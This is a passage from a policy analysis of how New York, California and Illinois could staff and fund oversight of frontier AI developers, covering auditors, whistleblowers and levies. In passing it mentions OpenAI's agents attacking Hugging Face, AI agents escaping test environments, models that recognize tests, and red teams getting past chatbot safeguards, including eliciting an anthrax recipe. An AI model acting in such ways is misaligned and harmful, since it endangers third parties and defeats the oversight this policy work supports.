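The attorney general's office can collect tips from workers, an important source of information that DIGIT mostly lacks. On September 17, 2026, James urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct at AI companies to come forward (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can do so through the office's confidential portal, according to Mondaq.

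DIGIT must also accept reports from the public, but its form is for critical safety incidents, and anyone using it must explain why the event qualifies. An engineer who knows that colleagues skipped a test for biological-weapons risks has no incident to report, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The attorney general's portal is the better place for that tip, and for tips from people who aren't sure which law the company broke.

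The tip could be valuable even if the engineer explained it badly, because a consumer lawyer can ask who decided to skip the test, who knew and where they wrote it down. The office could then demand specific messages instead of every document about testing.

California protects such an engineer better than New York does, because the RAISE Act contains no protection for workers. An employee in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected illegal conduct or serious danger to the public but usually requires workers to try to tell their employer first. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain others, so an engineer in San Francisco who contacted James instead would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

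### Should the same unit handle chatbots and frontier models?

A combined unit like ASSET has advantages because consumer AI companies and frontier developers overlap a lot. OpenAI, for example, sells a chatbot that teenagers use and also trains frontier models. A lawyer who has spent a year investigating the chatbot will know how the company keeps its safety records and which managers approve a release. A lawyer new to the company would have to learn this during the frontier case.

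The same investigators can also use several laws at once. According to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*, attorneys general can use laws that apply to almost any business to demand documents and compel testimony before they sue. If a tip did not show a RAISE Act violation, the unit could continue under consumer law without handing the file to another office. In Bonta's case against OpenAI, for example, SB 53 fit the facts awkwardly, but consumer law gave him a way to ask for a court order.

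Consumer work would also keep the investigators in practice. There are few large frontier developers, so a unit that oversaw only them might go years without taking a case to court, and its lawyers could be bad at questioning hostile witnesses even if they knew the statute well.

The main argument against a combined unit is that consumer cases could crowd out frontier ones. Suppose a unit has six lawyers who each work 1,700 hours a year, or 10,200 hours in total. It spends an hour on each of 3,000 complaints about scams and chatbots and 1,500 hours on each of four consumer investigations, which leaves 1,200 hours. If investigating whether a developer followed its framework would take 3,000 hours, the unit would have to drop two of the consumer investigations.

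A manager would find it hard to justify putting the frontier investigation ahead of the consumer ones. The consumer investigations have victims who call to ask about progress, and some of the victims may be children. The frontier investigation might end with a finding that the company did nothing wrong. Each decision to postpone it for a few months would be reasonable, but after several delays the developer would have replaced the model.

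Politics could make this worse. Mondaq points out that many attorneys general are elected and have reason to respond to issues voters care about. The bipartisan task force of attorneys general did not include catastrophic risk among the priorities it named in January 2026.

But voters also notice a frontier developer's failures when they are dramatic enough. The attorneys general of Alabama and California pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack despite having plenty of consumer work. Consumer work is therefore unlikely to stop a state from acting after a public disaster. It is more likely to crowd out less visible cases, such as a framework promise that a developer may have ignored or a risk summary that changed oddly from one quarter to the next. Pursuing those cases is also most likely to help prevent a disaster.

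New York's split between DIGIT and the attorney general protects some of this less visible work. DIGIT must review incident reports no matter how many scam complaints the attorney general receives, and the levy on large developers pays specifically for administering the RAISE Act. DIGIT could still face the same problem if Hochul gives it the wider role she proposed, because its managers would have to divide their attention between frontier developers and complaints about social media and chatbots.

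The weak point is the handoff between the two offices. New York City's help line lost most of the test complaints about hiring tools, even though its staff only had to forward calls. DIGIT's task is harder because it has to notice that a technical document may show a violation before forwarding it.

One fix would be for DIGIT to give one ASSET lawyer standing access to the filings, which the act seems to allow. If ten developers each filed four summaries a year and the lawyer spent five hours on each, the work would take 200 hours, or about 12% of one person's time. The lawyer wouldn't need to understand every test to notice when a developer's filings contradicted its public statements. Illinois gets part of this benefit automatically because its attorney general receives the incident and audit reports directly.

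James could also reserve a few people for frontier cases and keep them off complaints, but that arrangement might not last after she leaves office. The RAISE Act requires New York to have an office like DIGIT, while James created the ASSET Unit herself, and a later attorney general could give its lawyers other work. Legal 500 counts 13 new state attorneys general who will take office in January 2027. Some of them campaigned on AI safety, but others may decide that the same lawyers would be more useful on scams.

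## Can a state hire or borrow the expertise it lacks?

New York's attorney general could reserve a few lawyers for frontier cases, but that would not give her office anyone who can tell a safe model from a badly tested one. Most people with that skill work at AI companies, a few nonprofits and security firms, and government institutes. A state can try to hire them, pay others to find them, share them with other states, or rely on what national institutes publish.

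### How far behind are the states?

The UK AI Security Institute is the best guide to the staff and money this work requires. Its website lists "100+ technical staff," along with separate policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that it had roughly 100 employees in all, so the institute may have grown or may count staff differently. The newspaper also reports that the institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding.

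The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Members of Congress give the same figure in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), as part of $55 million for the parent agency's AI work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. The $10 million appropriation is the safer figure, though CAISI may also have other funding.

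CAISI's headcount is harder to establish, but its annual budget of $10 million sets a rough limit. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with benefits, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The British £360 million seems to be a total rather than a yearly budget. Even spread over ten years, it would provide nearly five times CAISI's annual funding.

No state has anything close to either institute. DIGIT, New York's frontier AI office, has only begun to hire. In August 2026 the state advertised for two assistant directors. The New York State Department of Financial Services lists their pay in *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) and *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026). The table compares it with the pay for a state engineering job,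 from the New York State Office of Information Technology Services' *Information Technology Architect 2 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2025), and with the pay that The New York Times reports for specialists.

| Job | Pay | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| New York State AI architect | $106,898–$131,665 a year | Official advertisement |
| DIGIT assistant director, policy or operations | $127,507–$160,911 a year | Official advertisement |
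| UK institute staff below senior leaders | Up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000) | Press report |
| AI company jobs that many UK institute staff gave up | "Multimillion-dollar" packages | Press report |

The last row probably includes stock that employees earn over several years. A $2 million package spread over four years would be $500,000 a year, about three times the most that DIGIT offered. New York's top salary is only about 17% lower than the UK institute's. A state could pay nearly as well as the most successful government team in the field, though both would pay far less than the companies.

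### Hiring with the developers' money

New York can make developers pay for its staff. Under the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), the Department of Financial Services charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs such as office space. A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share.

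The act doesn't say what the shares are proportional to. Suppose DIGIT costs $3 million a year and only two developers qualify, one with $59 billion in revenue and the other with $1 billion. Equal shares would be $1.5 million each. If the department split the cost in proportion to revenue, the larger company would pay $2.95 million and the smaller one $50,000. DIGIT can settle this by rule, and the department has experience with similar charges, which already fund its supervision of banks and insurers.

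The amounts would be trivial for these companies. Ten specialists at DIGIT's top advertised salary, plus 60% for benefits and overhead, would cost about $2.6 million a year. If ten developers split that equally, each would pay about $260,000, or 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns just enough to qualify.

The levy does not solve the pay problem, because DIGIT still hires within the state's salary system. New York could create a higher pay scale for these jobs and charge developers for it, but other state employees would reasonably ask why their work was worth less. The levy also covers only the cost of administering the act. That clearly includes reading filings, but may not include paying the attorney general's lawyers to sue or buying computers to test models, which the act doesn't require DIGIT to do.

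New York's hiring terms may put off some good candidates. For the policy post, the department asked for ten years of relevant experience, including three involving AI, though a doctorate could count for seven of the ten. Xander Davies, who is 25 and leads a red team at the UK institute, would probably fall short, although his team recently got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The department also doesn't sponsor work visas, which excludes many foreign researchers, and it listed the policy post as temporary.

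Those two jobs are for managers, and DIGIT may be more flexible about the specialists under them. The policy director will manage "AI experts" and the operations director will oversee contractors, so the office plans to have some technical help. The number of experts matters more than the managers' own skills.

AI jobs in state government often don't involve oversight. In January 2025, for example, the New York State Office of the Attorney General advertised a senior AI post to help the office adopt AI for its own work, such as handling legal documents. Someone with that background could help investigators search a million emails but might never have tested an AI model's capabilities.

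Governments that pay low salaries usually recruit specialists for a few years at a time. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that CAISI should be able to bring people in for "tours of duty," as the UK institute does. CAISI also takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. A state could copy both arrangements.

A state can't easily copy the work that attracts people to the UK institute. Its researchers test leading models, sometimes before release, and publish much of what they find. A specialist at DIGIT would mostly read confidential summaries of other people's tests. Some people would want that job because the state, unlike the UK institute, has the power to act on the results. But a state that hopes to recruit specialists at half the market rate or less should probably let them do some testing as well.

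Hiring from the companies also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, sold his Anthropic stock after he joined. A state would need to require its reviewers to sell similar holdings. Otherwise, someone who owned shares in one developer could read its rivals' confidential risk summaries. Former employees may also have to give up unvested stock, so joining a state agency could cost them more than the difference in salary.

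### Borrowing professors at Binghamton

New York is also turning to its state university system. In November 2026, Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. CBS News reports that 80 researchers there will independently test AI systems for safety and security. The center will also work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers.

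The state is not hiring the 80 researchers, who will stay at their home institutions and use computers provided by Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, and Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, lead the center temporarily. Both are eminent computer scientists. Empire AI has about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private money, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026), so computing power is unlikely to be the main constraint.

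The center itself has much less. In January, Governor Hochul's office announced a $30 million gift and a $25 million state investment (*Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center*, 2026). But the $25 million is for a building and equipment, and Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* calls it "proposed." The gift pays for the center's leadership, researchers and activities. If it had to last ten years, it would provide $37,500 a year for each of the 80 researchers, enough for only a small part of a professor's time.

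A small part of the right professor's time could still be very useful to a state agency. Morrisett told CBS News that the center could work on using formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as its designers specified, to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. Such expertise would have helped after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A state agency could never afford a full-time expert on every such subject.

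It is less clear whether the center will have enough people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Binghamton gives five examples of its faculty's AI research. One professor works on making large models more secure and reliable, while the others study AI-generated content, online abuse, misinformation and robots that assist blind people. None of the five involves biological weapons or elicitation. Researchers at the other universities may fill these gaps.

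The center's limited access to information is a bigger weakness. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. The center can test a released model as a customer would and check whether a published framework is vague, but it has no right to see an unreleased model or the internal tests behind a transparency report.

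DIGIT might be able to share some of what it receives with professors. The RAISE Act requires it to limit access to internal-use reports to "personnel authorized to know the information," and DIGIT could try to authorize a few professors. It may also send reports to other government entities. Binghamton, a public university, could arguably count as one, but a Columbia professor working from her own office is a weaker fit. DIGIT would be wise to settle who can have access, by rule or contract, before the first summaries arrive in spring 2027, and to require reviewers to work on its secure computers.

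The center seems reasonably independent of the developers, but some conflicts of interest are possible. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, led the donors and chairs Empire AI's board. This gives him influence over both the center's money and its computers, though he doesn't run a frontier developer. The governor's announcement doesn't name the other donors, and the university says the center will work with industry partners. Individual professors may also have research grants or consulting contracts with AI companies. Publishing a list of all donors and barring reviewers from judging companies that pay them would address most of these concerns.

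Professors' incentives might be a bigger problem. Universities reward them for new discoveries, not for noticing that a company's fifth quarterly summary leaves out a test that was in the fourth. DIGIT's own staff should read the summaries and send the professors specific questions, such as whether 30 failed attempts at a task justify the developer's conclusion.

### Should outside auditors do it?

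Illinois will rely on private firms for the yearly compliance audits that start in 2028. The state doesn't employ these auditors, so it needs little more than staff time to read their reports. An audit that took four people ten weeks at $300 an hour each would cost about $480,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

The audit would also give the attorney general evidence from someone other than the developer. Developers couldn't withhold bad results the way New York City employers could with bias audits.

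In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined how an independent reviewer could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They found that reviews could improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but that they also cost money, can damage a company's reputation and create a security risk because another organization then holds the company's secrets. They think practices from other industries can reduce these problems, and they describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive ways to run a review. Because the paper weighs options and does not report results from a series of completed reviews, it is better evidence about how to design an audit than about whether audits work.

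Who could carry one out depends on the promise being checked. The promises in the table are invented but typical.

| Promise in the framework | What the auditor would do | Could a firm that audits hiring tools do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety committee approves every release in writing | Compare release dates with signed approvals | Yes |
| Outside testers get two weeks with the final version | Check access logs and version numbers | Probably, with an engineer's help |
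| Stolen model weights are not a realistic risk | Try to break in, and inspect the security controls | No, but a cybersecurity firm could |
| Testers make a serious effort to bring out dangerous abilities | Repeat some tests with better prompts and tools | No |
| Safeguards stop the model from helping with biological weapons | Try to get past them, then judge how useful the answers are | No |

A firm that audits hiring tools could do part of a frontier audit, about as well as a competent accounting firm could. It knows how to request records, choose a sample and document its work, and its statisticians could check whether a developer ran enough trials. But calculating selection rates for men and women doesn't teach a firm how to elicit a model's abilities. Some of these firms also did poor work on New York City's hiring-tool audits, which are simpler.

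Few firms and nonprofits could do the work in the last two rows, and the developers already use several of them. METR and Irregular, for example, have tested OpenAI's models. A group that helps a developer test a model and later audits the developer's testing will be checking its own work. But if the state excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, it might have nobody qualified left.

Accounting had a similar conflict, and after the Enron scandal Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect the auditors. Illinois could at least require each auditor to disclose its other work for the developer and bar individuals from auditing tests they had helped run. It might also require a mixed team, with an accounting or compliance firm checking the records and a specialist lab repeating a few tests.

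The developer presumably pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient if the developer can replace it the next year. It would be better for the state to choose the auditor and charge the developer, and New York's levy could pay for DIGIT's contractors in this way. A developer might object to opening its files to a firm it didn't trust, so the state would probably have to let it reject a firm for good reason, such as the firm's work for a competitor.

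### Deciding who counts as an auditor

California is trying to organize the market for AI auditors before relying on it, through SB 813's independent audits and AB 1405's registry of auditors. The Government Operations Agency has to do most of the work on both in 2027.

A registry would help an official find auditors and see who has done which kind of work. But unless the state also checks auditors' skills, a listing would be little evidence of competence, and an auditor could still advertise it as an endorsement. A single category of "AI auditor" would be especially misleading, because it could include both firms that compare hiring rates and labs that test models for biological risks. California could avoid this by listing each firm's specialties and the evidence for them.

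To write good criteria for choosing auditors, though, the agency needs to know what a competent frontier audit looks like, so it still needs some expert help. It needs much less than it would to run the audits itself, and a panel of professors and former evaluators could probably write the criteria in a few months. The panel would also have to update them often, because models that can recognize a test may make last year's methods useless.

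Congress is considering a national version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) would license independent verification organizations. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summarizes a House bill that would require these verifiers to be technically qualified and independent of the AI industry, and would let the government revoke the licenses of those that lost their independence. The very largest developers would have to use a licensed verifier at least every six months and give it unredacted material. If such a bill passed, states could rely on the licenses instead of judging verifiers themselves, but they would still need to see the verifiers' reports.

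### Could the three states share a team?

California, New York and Illinois will receive very similar documents from the same companies. If ten developers each sent four internal-use summaries a year to all three states, the states would receive 120 filings covering only about 40 sets of facts. Three separate teams of specialists would spend much of their time answering the same questions.

A joint team would be cheaper. Six specialists at about $260,000 each would cost $1.56 million a year, or $520,000 for each of three states. The team could also cover more subjects, because three states together might have enough work for a full-time biologist even if one state did not. Specialists may also prefer working in a team of six to being the only technical person in an office of lawyers.

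State insurance regulators already share expertise in a similar way. Their national association runs an office that assesses the investments insurance companies hold, so each state doesn't have to employ its own analysts. New York's Department of Financial Services belongs to that association and would know how the arrangement works. But the association took many decades to develop and has members in every state, not just three.

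Confidentiality would be the first legal obstacle to a joint team. The RAISE Act doesn't expressly limit DIGIT to sharing reports with New York agencies, but if another state received a copy, that state's public records law would determine whether the copy was public. California's emergency office can share incident reports with "other state agencies," which probably means only those in California. The three legislatures might have to pass matching provisions before a joint team could read all the states' reports.

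The states would also have to agree on who manages the team and what happens when they disagree. New York might want a quick answer for a lawsuit while California was still negotiating with the developer. It would be simpler to share specialists but let each state make its own decisions. The attorneys general could still investigate together, but Illinois's attorney general shouldn't have to wait for California's before acting.

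Other states could pay to use the team without passing their own frontier AI law. An attorney general who sued a developer under ordinary consumer law would need the same kind of expert, usually for only a few months.

### Is this a job for the federal government?

Many people think that only a national body can assess the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, partly because such a body can get secret information. Knowing what terrorist groups have tried and where they failed helps in judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent is dangerous, and intelligence agencies keep most of that knowledge secret. The UK institute works with Britain's national security agencies and recruits from its intelligence services, which an Illinois emergency official can't do.

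Testing for weapons risk also creates dangerous material. The New York Times watched four experts at the UK institute get a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax. If every state ran such tests, each would have to protect the recipes and the methods for getting more. It would be safer to keep this material in one or two places with strong security.

A national body can also do the work once for everyone. A developer would understandably resist giving several states access to an unreleased model, since each copy or account would be another way for it to leak. Anthropic gave the UK institute access to its Mythos model, and the institute published findings six days after the model's announcement. The institute was the only government organization outside the United States with access, and no state can expect similar access soon.

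These are good reasons for states not to run their own weapons tests, but weaker reasons to leave everything to federal evaluators, whose findings may not remain available. Senator Ted Budd wrote to White House officials in June about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). His letter doesn't confirm the reports. If they are true, a state that depended on CAISI's publications would lose its main source of expert judgment and could do nothing about it.

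CAISI may also be underfunded. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make it permanent, told the July hearing that it would need close to $100 million a year. The bill offers $20 million. He proposed an amendment for the larger amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment.

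National institutes also study different questions from state enforcers. They test what a model can do, while an attorney general needs to know whether a developer lied about it or broke a promise in its framework. The UK institute shares its results with the company so that the company can fix the problem, and it keeps much of its research private. That is a sensible way to make models safer, but it leaves a state with little evidence for a lawsuit.

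The state needs someone who can interpret even published findings. Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that its testers found no way around a model's safeguards in 200 hours, and a month later the UK institute announces that it found a way in six hours. A lawyer might see a false statement, but a specialist would ask whether both teams tested the same version, whether they were trying to get the same kind of forbidden answer, and what tools each had. The attorney general might have a strong case if the developer had weakened a safeguard after its own tests, but there might be no violation if the institute had used a method nobody had thought of before.

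The state would also need its own expert witness. Federal agencies can usually refuse to let their employees testify in lawsuits the agencies aren't party to, and a state judge can't compel a British official to testify. The attorney general would have to hire a professor or a former evaluator, and someone in the office would have to know enough to choose a good one and find the weak points in the expert's report before the developer's lawyers did.

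States therefore need some technical staff even if they never test a model for weapons risk. Three to five people might be enough, including a security specialist and someone who has run frontier evaluations, with a biologist available when needed. At about $260,000 each, five people would cost $1.3 million a year.

Such a team could also use federal work when it is available. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's if the federal one is at least as strict. Developers that use the federal standard must send DIGIT a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. This would spare developers from writing two reports, but it would help New York only if someone at DIGIT could read the copy and recognize an incident that the attorney general needed to hear about that day.
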